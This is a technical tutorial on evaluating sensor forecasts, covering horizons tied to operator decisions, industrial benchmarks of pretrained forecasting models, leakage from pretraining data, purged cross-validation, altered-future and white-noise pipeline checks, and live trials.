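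A forecast's score at one step also differs from its average score over all steps up to that one. Averaged over minutes 1 to 60, the best forecast has an R² of 0.58 and an RMSE of 1.30 °C, about the same as a forecast 28 minutes ahead. A reader who sees "60-minute horizon" beside that figure may expect an error of 1.30 °C an hour ahead, but the error at that point is 1.67 °C. Published scores at the usual horizons of 96 to 720 steps are averages of this kind.

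### From the decision to the horizon

The right horizon depends on what the operator will do with the forecast. Suppose a temperature reading takes 5 minutes to reach the control room, the operator needs 5 minutes to decide, a standby cooler takes 10 minutes to start, and its effect takes another 10 minutes to reach the compressor. The decision cannot change any temperature less than 30 minutes after the latest reading. If the cooler then has to run for at least an hour, the operator needs forecasts for 30 to 90 minutes ahead:

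first useful horizon = data delay + time to decide + time to act + process delay

last useful horizon = first useful horizon + time the action must hold

The developer should score the forecasts over that range only. On the artificial sensor, the best forecast has an R² of 0.32 over minutes 30 to 90. Averaging over minutes 1 to 90 raises the R² to 0.46 by including 29 minutes for which the forecasts come too late to act on. If the operator only cares whether the temperature will pass 75 °C during that hour, the developer should forecast the hour's maximum, whose accuracy the average error does not measure.

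In Porto, Portugal, each metro train has a compressor unit on its roof that supplies air to systems such as the suspension. The unit has no backup, so its failure takes the train out of service. According to *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), the operator needs at least two hours' warning to remove a train safely. The unit records sensor readings every second but sends them only every five minutes, so the horizon has to be about two hours and five minutes.

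The company's suggested scoring rule does not require this. It counts a prediction as correct if the predicted failure interval overlaps the actual one, so an alarm that starts after the train has stopped can count as much as one that starts two hours before the stop.

Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025), in *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, measured the warning time directly on three months of data from 2022. They trained a neural network to reproduce half-hour windows of normal readings and treated a large reproduction error as a sign of trouble. A new window started every five minutes, to match the arrival of data. To avoid false alarms, they passed the results through a causal filter, which shortens the lead time. With their settings, an alarm requires at least five abnormal windows in a row after a normal period, so it comes 20 minutes after the first one.

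The alarm came before the train's own low-pressure warning, by 163 minutes for an air leak and by more than two days for an oil leak, and there were no false alarms. But the data contain only these two failures, and Jakobs and colleagues appear to have chosen the filter and the alarm threshold after seeing the test results. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the method would miss future leaks.

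### An industrial benchmark with horizons in clock time

*Pretrained forecasting models*, also called time-series foundation models, are networks trained once on a large collection of series from many fields. Users can apply them to a new series without further training, which is called *zero-shot* forecasting. Zero-shot forecasting appeals to plants with little data of their own, but it makes test data harder to choose.

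In October 2026, a team at the industrial software company Cognite released a benchmark for such models. Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026), in *IND-Eval*, assembled 187 forecasting tasks from nine public sources. Six sources form what they call the industrial core:

- offshore drilling in Australia
- Brazilian oil wells
- a test facility for mixed flows of liquid and gas
- a microgrid, which is a small local power network
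- presses that make pharmaceutical tablets
- a compressor from the Porto metro, recorded in 2020

The other three are the ETT transformer data, the electricity use of 370 customers, and simulated solar power from 137 plants.

Most core tasks outside the tablet and compressor data have a horizon of 512 or 1,024 steps. A horizon of 512 steps lasts 8.5 minutes on a drilling rig that logs every second and 43 hours in the microgrid data, which are averaged over five minutes. Across the core tasks, horizons range from five minutes to about two days. Haugland and colleagues limit the input to 4,096 steps, which covers 68 minutes of readings taken every second or two weeks of five-minute averages.

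The team based these horizons on the structure of the data rather than on operational decisions, and acknowledges that it has not validated the tasks with operators. For the metro compressor, the horizons are 5, 10 and 30 minutes, so the longest is a quarter of the notice the operator wants. The team also removed the periods of four reported leaks. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023) lists four air leaks between April and July 2020, taken from the company's failure reports. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model follows the compressor in normal operation over the next half-hour, but does not test whether it can warn of a leak.

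A similar gap exists between the oil-well forecasts and their use. *3W Dataset 2.0.0* (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2026) describes data that the oil company Petrobras publishes to help detect events such as blocked pipelines early enough to act. The data include real recordings, computer simulations and examples that experts drew by hand. Predicting future pressure readings with low error may help with detection, but that error doesn't measure how well a model detects events.

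Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) excluded all data sampled more often than once a minute from *fev-bench*, a general benchmark of 100 tasks. They argue that users of such data usually want to detect or classify anomalies rather than forecast. Porto's requirement supports this view, although an operator who continuously adjusts a valve or a drill may well need a forecast for the next few minutes.

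### Two steps of scaling

A benchmark that combines pressures, temperatures and flow rates needs errors without units. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's average miss by the average change over one cycle in the past readings:

MASE = mean of |y − ŷ| over the forecast steps / mean of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over the past readings

Here m is the length of the cycle in steps. If there is no fixed cycle, m is 1 and the denominator is the average change from one reading to the next.

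A MASE above 1 does not mean that a forecast is worse than persistence, because the denominator covers one step and the numerator may cover an hour. On the artificial sensor, the best possible 60-minute forecast has a MASE of 5.9, while persistence has 6.7. Haugland and colleagues therefore divide again:

scaled error = MASE of the model / MASE of the seasonal naive forecast

In the example this gives 0.88, or a skill of 0.12. Each task's score covers all steps up to the horizon. The team takes the geometric mean over the tasks of each source, then over the nine sources. In a geometric mean, halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. The microgrid supplies 58% of the scored series, so giving each source the same weight stops it from dominating the result.

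The table shows the results of three models released between October 2025 and August 2026: TimesFM-3 from Google, Chronos-2 from Amazon and TiRex-2 from the Austrian company NX-AI. Lower is better, and bold marks the best model.

| Source | Horizons | TimesFM-3 | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro compressor | 5–30 min | **0.354** | 0.409 | 0.394 |
| Flow test facility | 17–34 min | **0.617** | 0.754 | 0.957 |
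| Electricity use | 12 h–8 weeks | 0.699 | **0.680** | 0.723 |
| Tablet presses | 5–30 min | **0.729** | 0.744 | 0.736 |
| Oil wells | 8.5–34 min | **0.756** | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| ETT transformers | 12 h–8 weeks | **0.836** | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| Microgrid | 85 min–43 h | **0.841** | 0.864 | 0.901 |
| Solar power | 8 h–8 weeks | **0.869** | 0.891 | 0.911 |
| Offshore drilling | 8.5 min–3.4 h | 0.924 | 0.915 | **0.899** |
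| All nine sources | | **0.713** | 0.755 | 0.779 |

TimesFM-3 comes first on seven of the nine sources but last on drilling, where TiRex-2 is best. Scores differ by 0.18 on average between two randomly chosen sources, and by 0.05 between two models on the same source. Haugland and colleagues conclude that a company should choose a model by its results on similar equipment rather than by the overall score.

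Second place is especially uncertain. Most of Chronos-2's lead over TiRex-2 comes from the flow test facility, where the 12 tasks cover only six recorded events. Without that source, Chronos-2 would score 0.755 overall and TiRex-2 0.760. When the team scored the whole predicted distribution instead of a single value, TiRex-2 did slightly better, with 0.537 against 0.539 for Chronos-2.

### Why the compressor scores 0.35 and the drilling rigs 0.92

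The scores in the table depend on the baseline as well as on how predictable the equipment is. In five of the six core sources, and in part of the microgrid data, the team found no fixed cycle it could use, so the "seasonal naive" forecast there is plain persistence.

Persistence is a weak baseline when the horizon is long compared with the time over which a sensor's readings stay correlated. If the last reading is unrelated to the future one and readings are normally distributed, always forecasting the mean gives a skill of 0.29, as on the white-noise compressor, or a scaled error of 0.71. Scaled errors of 0.73 on the tablet presses and 0.76 on the oil wells therefore do not prove that a model predicts more than the usual level. The mean of the recent readings would have been a useful extra baseline.

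The result for the metro compressor is more convincing. For any constant forecast, the error of persistence is at most the distance from the last reading to the constant plus the distance from the constant to the future reading. If the last reading is as typical as the later ones, those distances are equal on average, so a constant forecast can't have a scaled error below 0.5. TimesFM-3 scored 0.35, which suggests that it can follow the compressor's cycle of pumping when the pressure drops too low and stopping when the tanks are full.

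The choice of test windows probably lowered the compressor score as well. Haugland and colleagues kept only stretches with enough recent activity and dropped those that went flat. For nine of the ten groups of oil-well events, they dropped windows in which every channel was nearly flat by the end of the input and stayed that way through the target. Persistence is nearly perfect on a flat signal, so removing flat windows favours the models over persistence.

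No future value reaches the models this way. But the rules that exclude flat windows depend partly on the target, as the team states. An operator at the forecast origin therefore could not know whether the published score applies to the current window. A plant whose compressor is often idle should expect a smaller advantage over persistence.

A score near 1 is also hard to interpret. The best possible one-minute forecast for the artificial sensor has a scaled error of 0.9975, so 0.92 on the drilling data could be a poor result or close to the best achievable. Comparing it with the score of a model trained on the drilling data would help show which, but the benchmark does not yet include any such models.

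Other tests have been less favourable to pretrained models. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), Chronos-2 matched or did worse than the last-value forecast on the single-target datasets. That is compatible with its average of 0.755 here, since the results depend on which sensors and horizons the testers choose.

### Why a chronological split is not enough

A chronological split keeps the test period out of the training data when developers train a model on a plant's own readings. But with a pretrained model, someone else chose most of the training data, possibly years after the test period. The electricity data in the benchmark end in 2014 and the ETT data in 2018. A tester can hide the last months of either series from the input, but a model trained in 2025 may already have learned from them.

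Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this *parametric leakage* because the information is in the model's parameters. Checking the inputs will not reveal this kind of leakage, which they distinguish from leakage through inputs such as the centred averages and decomposed series described earlier.

The simplest case is direct overlap, where the test series was in the training collection. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through 22 pretrained models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models, and datasets used to test one model were often used to train another. Dataset names don't reliably reveal this overlap. The same electricity records appear as "Electricity" in some collections and "ECL" in another, and one Australian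 demand series also appears under a new name with its values divided by 1,000.

Correlated series can also leak information about the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid without having trained on any metro data. When its training data for buses, roads and trains stopped at the start of the test period, the mean absolute error was 439. When those series continued through the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower. This is the same problem as the heat wave in the example of two compressors with different end dates, but the user of a pretrained model cannot fix it by imposing a common cut-off.

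Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the target. Meyer and colleagues also tested a case with a smaller share of related series, training a small network on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices. In one version the indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020, including the pandemic crash. The network then forecast the American S&P 500 index, which was in neither version. Until 1 May 2020, the average error was about 190 points with the later data and 217 without, a difference of 12%. The later data helped in eight of ten runs. After 1 May, the errors were nearly equal.

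Industrial series also share shocks, such as storms that hit neighbouring wind farms or a heat wave that raises both electricity demand and transformer temperatures. The size of the effect in those cases is unknown, and the two experiments differ too much to give a typical figure.

### Disclosure and its limits

Benchmark organisers cannot inspect most training collections, so they rely on what developers disclose. Shchur and colleagues require developers to report every task for which they trained on any part of the dataset at the same sampling rate. The benchmark then replaces the model's scores on those tasks with those of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. In the published results, this affected 28% of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2.

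Substitution keeps every model's average on the same 100 tasks. Dropping a task for everyone whenever one developer reports an overlap would gradually shrink the benchmark. But substitution favors models that perform worse than Chronos-Bolt and disadvantages those that perform better, and the Amazon team behind the benchmark also develops the Chronos models. Substitution made little difference here, since the ranking stayed the same when the team left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks with a reported overlap for any other model.

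The rule covers two situations. A model trained on the earlier part of a test series has used only information available at the forecast origin. Its score is valid for a plant that can supply its own history for training, but not as a zero-shot result for a new machine. A model trained on the test period itself has already been fitted to the values it is supposed to predict, so nobody could reproduce its score in live use.

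Shchur and colleagues do not count training on hourly values as an overlap with a test on 15-minute values of the same series, but Meyer and colleagues argue that it should count because the two versions rise and fall together. This question arises for the metro compressor data, which *It's TIME* includes at five-minute resolution and the Cognite benchmark includes at ten-second resolution.

Haugland and colleagues checked each model's published training information for each source. They found no mention of the six core sources, but no developer fully discloses its training data, so they label these cases "unresolved" rather than clean. The documentation for Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 does list the electricity and solar data or close derivatives. TimesFM-3's training data may also overlap with the electricity and solar data, and all three models' training data may overlap with ETT.

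On the core sources alone, the scaled errors are 0.674 for TimesFM-3, 0.732 for Chronos-2 and 0.757 for TiRex-2, so the order is unchanged. All three errors are lower than on the full benchmark, but this comparison cannot show whether overlap helped, because the three shared sources mostly have a real seasonal baseline, which is harder to beat than persistence. Chronos-2's only first place in the table is on electricity, by 0.019, and its developers say that they excluded the test portions of that data.

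Even when a model is trained only on simulated data, information about the test data can reach it through its designer, as Haugland and colleagues acknowledge. They trained such models to forecast two types of unstable flow in oil wells. Adding data from simulated networks of springs and weights to an equal share of data from a general simulator lowered the scaled error from 0.703 to 0.639 for one type and from 0.714 to 0.677 for the other. However, the team chose the spring networks after examining the inputs of the test windows and some preliminary forecast scores, and kept no separate wells for a final test.

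### How much does having seen the data help?

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) show that comparing a model's error on old data with its error on data recorded after its release can fail to measure the effect of contamination. In their daily rainfall data from American gauges, the records from 2024 onwards were easier to forecast than those from 2010 to 2014, so comparing the two periods would mostly have measured a change in the rain.

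Yang and colleagues found a better comparison in the training files of Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2. The files include one group of gauges from the national network but not their neighbours. Yang and colleagues took 299 windows from gauges in the files and 300 from gauges outside them, all from 2010 to 2014. Each window had 512 days of input and 64 days to forecast. They checked the 299 windows against the files day by day. The typical outside gauge was 39 km from the nearest one in the files.

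The usual scaled error (MASE) was useless for comparing models here. About 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was nearly always zero, and models of different sizes had exactly the same MASE on at least 97% of windows. The team instead used cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the values that occurred.

Four versions of Chronos, with 20 million to 709 million parameters, did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on than on those they had not. For the 46-million-parameter version, cross-entropy was 3.7% higher on the training gauges. Five models from other families, whose published training lists do not include these gauges, showed the same pattern. Rain at the gauges Chronos trained on therefore seems to have been harder to predict.

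That difficulty could hide a small benefit from training, so the team calculated how large the benefit could be. The upper limit was 4.2% to 4.6% of cross-entropy in the raw comparison, 4.8% to 5.2% after adjusting for difficulty, and up to 5.7% after also allowing for neighbouring gauges that record the same storms. A comparison with the other model families gave a limit of 5.8%. At the adjusted limit of 4.8% for the 46-million version, training would raise the probability given to the observed values by about 10% on average (a geometric mean over the forecast), though not necessarily on any particular day.

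These limits are lower than 11.5%, the smallest true advantage the experiment would have detected reliably. They are lower because the observed difference went in the opposite direction, and they also depend on the adjustment being right.

To find out when training on a series does help, Yang and colleagues planted copies of other rainfall windows in a small training set and continued training six models on it. Exact copies had a detectable effect on five of the models after 8 to 80 exposures, but none on a version of Moirai even after 320. The team estimates that each day of these rainfall records appeared unmixed with other series only about 1.2 times in the original training of Chronos, which could explain why that model gained so little.

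### How far the rainfall result applies

A limit of 4% to 6% is reassuring for Chronos on daily rainfall, but it cannot be used to correct other scores. Machine signals are often smoother and more repetitive than rain, which may make them easier to memorise. Popular series may also appear many times in a training collection. If a developer combines several archives that contain the electricity data under different names, the model will train on the same readings more often than Chronos trained on the rain gauges.

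The study also could not measure the kind of leak found in Madrid. Both groups of gauges had neighbours in the training files that recorded the same weather, so any benefit from those neighbours largely cancels out. In the planted experiment, two versions of TimesFM improved detectably after 20 exposures to blends containing a test window and after 40 exposures to near-copies of it, without training on the window itself. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which Moirai scored worse on most of the affected datasets after being retrained without the benchmark's training portions.

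The percentages refer to cross-entropy, so they cannot be directly converted to the Cognite benchmark's scaled errors. But several leads in that benchmark are only 2% or 3%, and an undetected advantage of a few per cent could account for them. TimesFM-3's lead on the oil wells, 0.756 against 0.837 for the next model, is harder to explain this way.

Meyer and colleagues propose that test data should be new to every model and start after the latest training cut-off among the models compared. A plant can meet both conditions with its own unpublished readings if it waits until it has enough from after the newest model's release. The change in rainfall between decades does not undermine such a test, because all the models forecast the same new period. If the plant cannot wait, it can use older unpublished readings. These rule out direct overlap with the training data, but a model may still benefit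 from having trained on public weather or load series from the same dates.

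## One sensor forecast evaluated from raw data to reported score

A plant's own unpublished readings give a sound test only if the developer handles them in the right order. Suppose the compressor's log records the temperature every minute for one year, starting on 1 January. The model forecasts the temperature 60 minutes ahead. Its inputs are the raw reading and the trailing 15-minute average for each of the last 120 minutes.

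An artificial record shows what score a correct evaluation should produce. Take the artificial compressor from the comparison of horizons, whose temperature varies around 70 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and add white sensor noise of the same size. Single readings then have a standard deviation of 2.83 °C. Three things limit a forecast made h minutes ahead:

error variance = 4(1 − φ²ʰ) + φ²ʰP + 4, with φ = 0.99

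The first term is the wandering after the origin. P is the uncertainty about the underlying temperature at the origin, which is 0.49 after the best possible filtering of past readings. The last term is the noise in the reading to be predicted. At 60 minutes the terms are 2.80, 0.15 and 4, which gives a lowest possible RMSE of 2.64 °C, so a much lower reported RMSE means there is a mistake somewhere.

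### The decision comes first

Suppose a relay shuts down the compressor when a single reading passes a limit, and a standby machine takes an hour to start. The operator then needs a forecast of the single reading one hour ahead, so the target is the raw value x(t+60) and the horizon is 60 minutes. Setting both before seeing any forecast errors avoids the temptation to switch to an easier target.

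The developer should settle the scoring rules at the same time. Here the measure is RMSE, and the model has to beat the better of persistence and the training mean. *4Cast Lab* chooses between these two baselines using only the training rows. It also never fills in a missing target, because that would mean scoring the model against an invented reading.

### The gap before the test period

January to September serve for training, October for validation, and November and December for testing. The first test origin, T, is 00:00 on 1 November. A training row with origin s has its target at s + h, and a model in use at T can only have learned from targets already observed:

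s + h ≤ T, so the last training origin is T − h

With a 60-minute horizon, the last training origin is 23:00 on 31 October. The 59 origins from 23:01 to 23:59 are excluded because their outcomes were still unknown at midnight. The same rule applies between September and October. It removes very few rows from a year of 525,600 readings, but developers have to remove them themselves because *4Cast Lab* does not.

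All inputs to the first test forecast except the last are October readings. The lookback window starts at 22:01, and the average labelled 22:01 includes readings from as early as 21:47. This is not leakage, because an operator at midnight has those readings too. If the developer allowed only November readings as inputs, the first forecast would be at 02:13, and the test would lose 133 origins for no benefit.

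### Training data on both sides of a test fold

If the record is short, the developer may prefer cross-validation during development, for example testing on August and training on the months before and after it. The rule for training data from before August is unchanged. Training data from after August can leak test data, because its inputs may include August readings that the model has to predict in the test.

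Let T now be the last test origin. Its target is the reading at T + h. A later training row with origin s and a lookback of L minutes has its first input at s − L + 1, which must come after T + h. The first safe origin is therefore T + L + h, and the developer skips

L + h − 1 = 120 + 60 − 1 = 179 origins

The trailing average reaches further back. With a width of w minutes, the oldest average in the window includes w − 1 readings from before the window, so the number rises to

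L + h + w − 2 = 120 + 60 + 15 − 2 = 193 origins

If the last test target is the reading at 23:59 on 31 August, training resumes at 02:13 on 1 September. A model that receives only the latest average, rather than one for each minute of the window, needs the shorter gap of 179. An exponential average has no exact gap because it never fully drops an old reading. If each new reading gets a weight of one eighth, readings older than 35 minutes have a combined weight of just under 1%, and the developer has to decide whether that is small enough.

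Finance researchers call this kind of procedure *purged cross-validation*. Marcos López de Prado developed it in 2017 for trading models, whose outcomes can take days to become known. Purging removes training rows whose outcome period overlaps that of a test row. An *embargo* then removes more rows after the test fold, often a fixed percentage of the data. For the compressor, overlapping outcome periods account for 59 of the 193 origins, so the embargo has to cover the other 134. An embargo of 0.01% of the year would last only 53 minutes, and one of 1% would waste more than three days, so it is better to calculate the gap from the windows. Hewamalage and colleagues trace the idea of dropping a block around the test data to statistical papers from 1994 and 2000.

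Even with a correct gap, cross-validation should only help to choose settings. The final score should still come from November and December.

### Fitting, choosing and opening the test set

Every quantity estimated from data has to come from the training rows. These quantities include the mean and standard deviation used for scaling, the values that replace missing inputs, the outlier limits, and the list of inputs to keep. The developer applies them unchanged to October. In cross-validation, the code estimates them again for each fold from that fold's training rows.

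*4Cast Lab* sets out this rule for each step. An earlier version calculated replacement values and outlier limits and selected inputs once for the whole training period, so the validation folds influenced all three. Correcting the first two changed the scores in a purpose-made test by 0.03 or less. The input selection error was more serious, as in scikit-learn's demonstration with random features. With 80 rows and 120 inputs of pure noise, selecting the inputs once gave a cross-validated AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.42 when selecting them within each fold.

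The developer then uses the October data to choose the lookback, the filter width and the checkpoint. All candidates should forecast from the same origins. On the artificial sensor, a linear forecast from the latest raw reading alone has an expected RMSE of 2.72 °C. Replacing that reading with a trailing average gives 2.65 °C for a width of 5 minutes, 2.64 °C for 15 and 2.68 °C for 60. Smoothing the input therefore slightly improves the forecast of the raw target. The 15-minute width is the best of the three, but it beats the 5-minute width by only 0.01 °C. One month of data could easily reverse that order, so the developer should not present it as a finding about compressors.

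The developer chose the settings to make October's error small, so that error is too favourable to report. The developer then refits the chosen model on data from January to October, using the same steps and the same number of training passes.

Before scoring November and December, the developer should save the code, the settings, the test origins and the rule for deciding whether the model has succeeded. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026), which compares forecasts of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, goes further. A public timestamp proves that its design and analysis code existed before any pretrained model made a forecast, and a log records every later deviation. A plant can get much of the same protection by sending the files to a colleague.

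Then the developer opens the test set once. Any later version of the model needs a new test period.

### Altering the future

The developer should run two checks of the whole pipeline before opening the test set, since neither requires the real test scores. In the first, the developer chooses a forecast origin, such as 14:00 on 5 November, and replaces every later reading with arbitrary values. The inputs and the forecast at 14:00 must stay the same, because a forecast can use only readings available at its origin.

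Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, call this property *prefix invariance*. They tested it in language models, which must not use later words when predicting the next one. They changed the last item of a sequence and compared the model's internal values at all earlier positions. In correct models the difference was exactly zero. The method located all 192 faults they had planted and also exposed a real error in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H.

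Three other models passed Kim and colleagues' test perfectly because, as loaded, they gave the same output for any input. Kim and colleagues now accept a pass only if the test also detects a planted fault. For the compressor, the developer can plant one by replacing the trailing average with a centred one, which should make the check fail. The first tests also used sequences of 48 items, which were too short to reveal the error in the released models. It appears only beyond position 128 in one model and 256 in the other, where the software starts a new block. Likewise, a pipeline that processes sensor data in daily batches needs a test record longer than a day.

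Tiny differences can come from rounding rather than a leak. Kim and colleagues told the two apart by varying the size of the alteration, because the effect of a leak grows with the alteration and rounding error does not.

The developer should run the check at two levels. The first keeps the trained model fixed and tests the filters and input windows. It can't detect leakage in training, because a model that has already learned from November will give the same forecast even if the developer alters the November data afterwards. For the second, the developer replaces everything after 00:00 on 1 November and reruns the pipeline from the raw file with the same random seed. The scaling constants, filter width, checkpoint and fitted parameters must not change. This rerun catches normalisation over the whole year and a checkpoint chosen by its test error.

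Passing the altered-future test at a few forecast origins is weak evidence that a pipeline has no leaks. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, proves that no program can certify every possible pipeline as free of future data if the time a value becomes available may depend on the data. When a fixed schedule determines availability, as for most sensors, a program can check the pipeline's structure without running it. Fonseca compared such a checker with the altered-future test on 53 artificial pipelines designed to be difficult, 33 of which had leaks. The altered-future test missed 18 of the leaking pipelines. The structural checker missed none, but it rejected 15 of the 20 sound pipelines.

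The misses had three causes. Some leaks occurred only between the origins tested. In others, the altered values were too similar to the originals to push a reading across a threshold. The rest involved future values with false, earlier timestamps. The first two problems are simple to fix by testing hundreds of origins, including the start of the record, midnight and the clock changes, and by using both small and extreme replacement values. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), which applies the test to stock-trading signals, also deletes the later rows. This helps catch a common programming error in which a negative list position silently counts back from the end, so a request for data from before the record began returns the newest readings.

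The test still misses leakage caused by false timestamps. If a reading stamped 13:58 reached the control room at 14:03, the archive places it before the 14:00 origin, so the test leaves it unchanged. The test also cannot detect whether a pretrained model learned from the test period or whether the developer chose an easy target.

### Running the pipeline on noise

For the second check, the developer replaces the whole year of readings with white noise that has the same mean and standard deviation, keeps the raw target and runs everything again. No method can forecast white noise, so the skill against the training mean should be zero or slightly negative. The baseline has to be the mean because persistence is too easy to beat on white noise. With nearly 88,000 test forecasts, a skill of 0.01 would be far too large to be luck.

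This check catches any step that leaks the target into the inputs, such as decomposing the whole series or miscounting time steps. It also catches the faulty input selection in *4Cast Lab*, and choices made on the test data if there are enough of them.

The noise test would miss a centred 15-minute average in this pipeline. The average labelled 14:00 includes readings up to 14:07. Those readings don't help predict the 15:00 value in white noise, but in the artificial compressor data they shorten the real horizon to 53 minutes and lower the best RMSE from 2.64 to 2.61 °C. Repeating the noise test with a one-minute horizon would reveal the leak, and the altered-future test detects it at any horizon.

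Running the pipeline on white noise also fails to reveal a random split of overlapping windows, because neighbouring targets in white noise are unrelated. Neighbouring targets in a random walk are similar, so the developer should also run the pipeline on a random walk, with persistence as the baseline. The white-noise test can also miss a smoothed target, because 15-minute averages an hour apart share no readings, so smoothing the target would not create any skill on noise. No simulated series can test for late data or for a pretrained model's knowledge of real events.

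*4Cast Lab* shows why the random-walk version is worth running. Its simulation used 200 random walks and ten models for each. The model selected by cross-validation had a test R² of at least 0.5 in more than 90% of cases. The model with the best test-set result appeared to beat persistence in 32% of cases. When the software selected the model without the test set and required a statistically significant lead, false successes fell to 0–1%. However, with 60 test months, this stricter rule detected a fairly strong real signal in only 36% of cases. The simulation also revealed a bug in one of the program's significance tests that earlier comparisons with other software had missed.

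### What to report

The following table gives the RMSEs, in degrees Celsius, that the best possible model would achieve on the artificial sensor. The last two columns are for forecasts of the 15-minute average ending at the target time.

| Minutes ahead | Model | Persistence | Training mean | R² | Model, 15-min average | R², 15-min average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.47 | 3.18 | 2.83 | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.54 |
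| 60 | 2.64 | 3.41 | 2.83 | 0.13 | 1.69 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.83 | 0.07 | 1.85 | 0.16 |

Each horizon has its own row because a single average would hide how quickly the forecast becomes less useful as the horizon grows. If the developer trains a separate model for each horizon, the gap before the test period also changes, to 30 or 90 minutes.

At 60 minutes the skill is 0.23 against persistence but only 0.07 against the training mean. The smaller figure is the fairer measure because the training mean is the stronger baseline at this horizon. For a machine with a daily cycle, the comparison should also include the seasonal naive forecast. The raw score should come first because the relay acts on single readings. A clearly labelled smoothed score is worth reporting beside it, since it shows that much of the raw error is sensor noise that a better model could not remove.

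The report should also show how much the error varies between origins. November and December contain 87,780 usable origins, but forecasts made a minute apart share most of their errors. Together they estimate the 60-minute RMSE only as precisely as about 10,500 independent forecasts would, so the standard error is 0.018 °C, rather than the 0.006 °C obtained by treating them all as independent. Listing the RMSE for each week is a simple way to show the spread. On the artificial sensor, the weekly figures would vary by chance alone with a standard deviation of about 0.05 °C. If one week of real data had an RMSE of 3.2 °C, the developer should look for a change in the machine or the sensor.

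Finally, the report needs to state when each input became available. If readings arrive five minutes late, the forecast made at 14:00 has to use the 13:55 reading, and the best RMSE for 15:00 rises to 2.66 °C. Training origins then have to stop 65 minutes before the first test origin, so that the last training target has arrived by then.

Delays are more troublesome when the inputs come from outside the plant. Suppose the developer adds a weather forecast because the compressor runs hotter on warm days. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) examined 128,656 weather-driven power and demand forecasts for Great Britain. The archive labels each forecast with the time its weather model started, but customers received it roughly three to seven hours later. As a result, the latest forecast labelled before an electricity auction closed was often not yet available to anyone. For the American GFS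 model and the day-ahead auction, this happened on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. The auction time shifts with the British clock change while the weather model's schedule stays fixed, so a developer who checked only winter data would have found almost no sign of the problem.

The effect on accuracy was unpredictable across variables, models and seasons. The wrongly chosen forecasts had errors between 24% lower and 9% higher than those of the forecasts available in time. Measured values also change after publication, and the archive had revised wind output as much as 32 days after delivery. Alfalah recommends reporting publication times, the time allowed for acting on a forecast, and how often the simple rule would have picked a different forecast. Where the archive has overwritten old values, nobody can reconstruct what was known at the time, so plants should start saving every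 input as it arrives.

### A trial on live data

A live trial deals with late data, revisions, false timestamps and pretraining on the test period at once. The model runs beside the existing system without controlling anything. Each minute, the software stores the forecast, the time, the model version and the inputs exactly as received, in a file whose entries nobody can edit. It adds the outcome an hour later. The trial still needs the right target and proper baselines, because running live doesn't make an easy target harder to predict.

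*TS-Arena* (2025) runs this kind of test publicly for electricity load, generation and prices. Participants must submit forecasts before the next value is recorded, and the platform rejects late entries. It also keeps superseded data so anyone can check what was known at each forecast origin.

The main drawback of testing on live forecasts is the time it takes. On the artificial compressor, about a week of live forecasts would give an 80% chance of showing that the model beats the training mean. Daily forecasts accumulate far more slowly. Nicolaysen had 361 daily origins from 2025, enough to detect a difference of 0.41 percentage points in the average percentage error. Three pretrained models beat both older methods by 0.95 to 1.35 points, but their training data might have included that year. Only 14 origins came after the release of the newest model. Their leads on those were similar, at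 0.73 to 1.33 points, but with so few origins the smallest detectable difference was 2.99 points, so Nicolaysen reports the result as undetermined. If precision improves with the square root of the number of origins, detecting a one-point difference would take roughly two to four months of daily forecasts. Nicolaysen has started issuing and logging new forecasts every day.

Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner (2019), in *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*, warn wind and solar operators that even for a small portfolio, a trial usually takes significant staff time for about six months and can delay the use of a forecast by up to a year. For a single plant, a trial with many suppliers may cost more than a year's forecasting contract. They suggest that these buyers choose a supplier by its methods and experience, pay it partly by results and make it easy to replace.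 A plant that has built its own model has less reason to skip the trial, because it already has the sensors and pays no outside supplier.

Möhrlen and colleagues advise testing on past data if the trial period would not include the difficult conditions the user cares about. If the compressor overheats only in July, a live trial that starts in September must run for ten months before it covers the hours the plant wanted to forecast.
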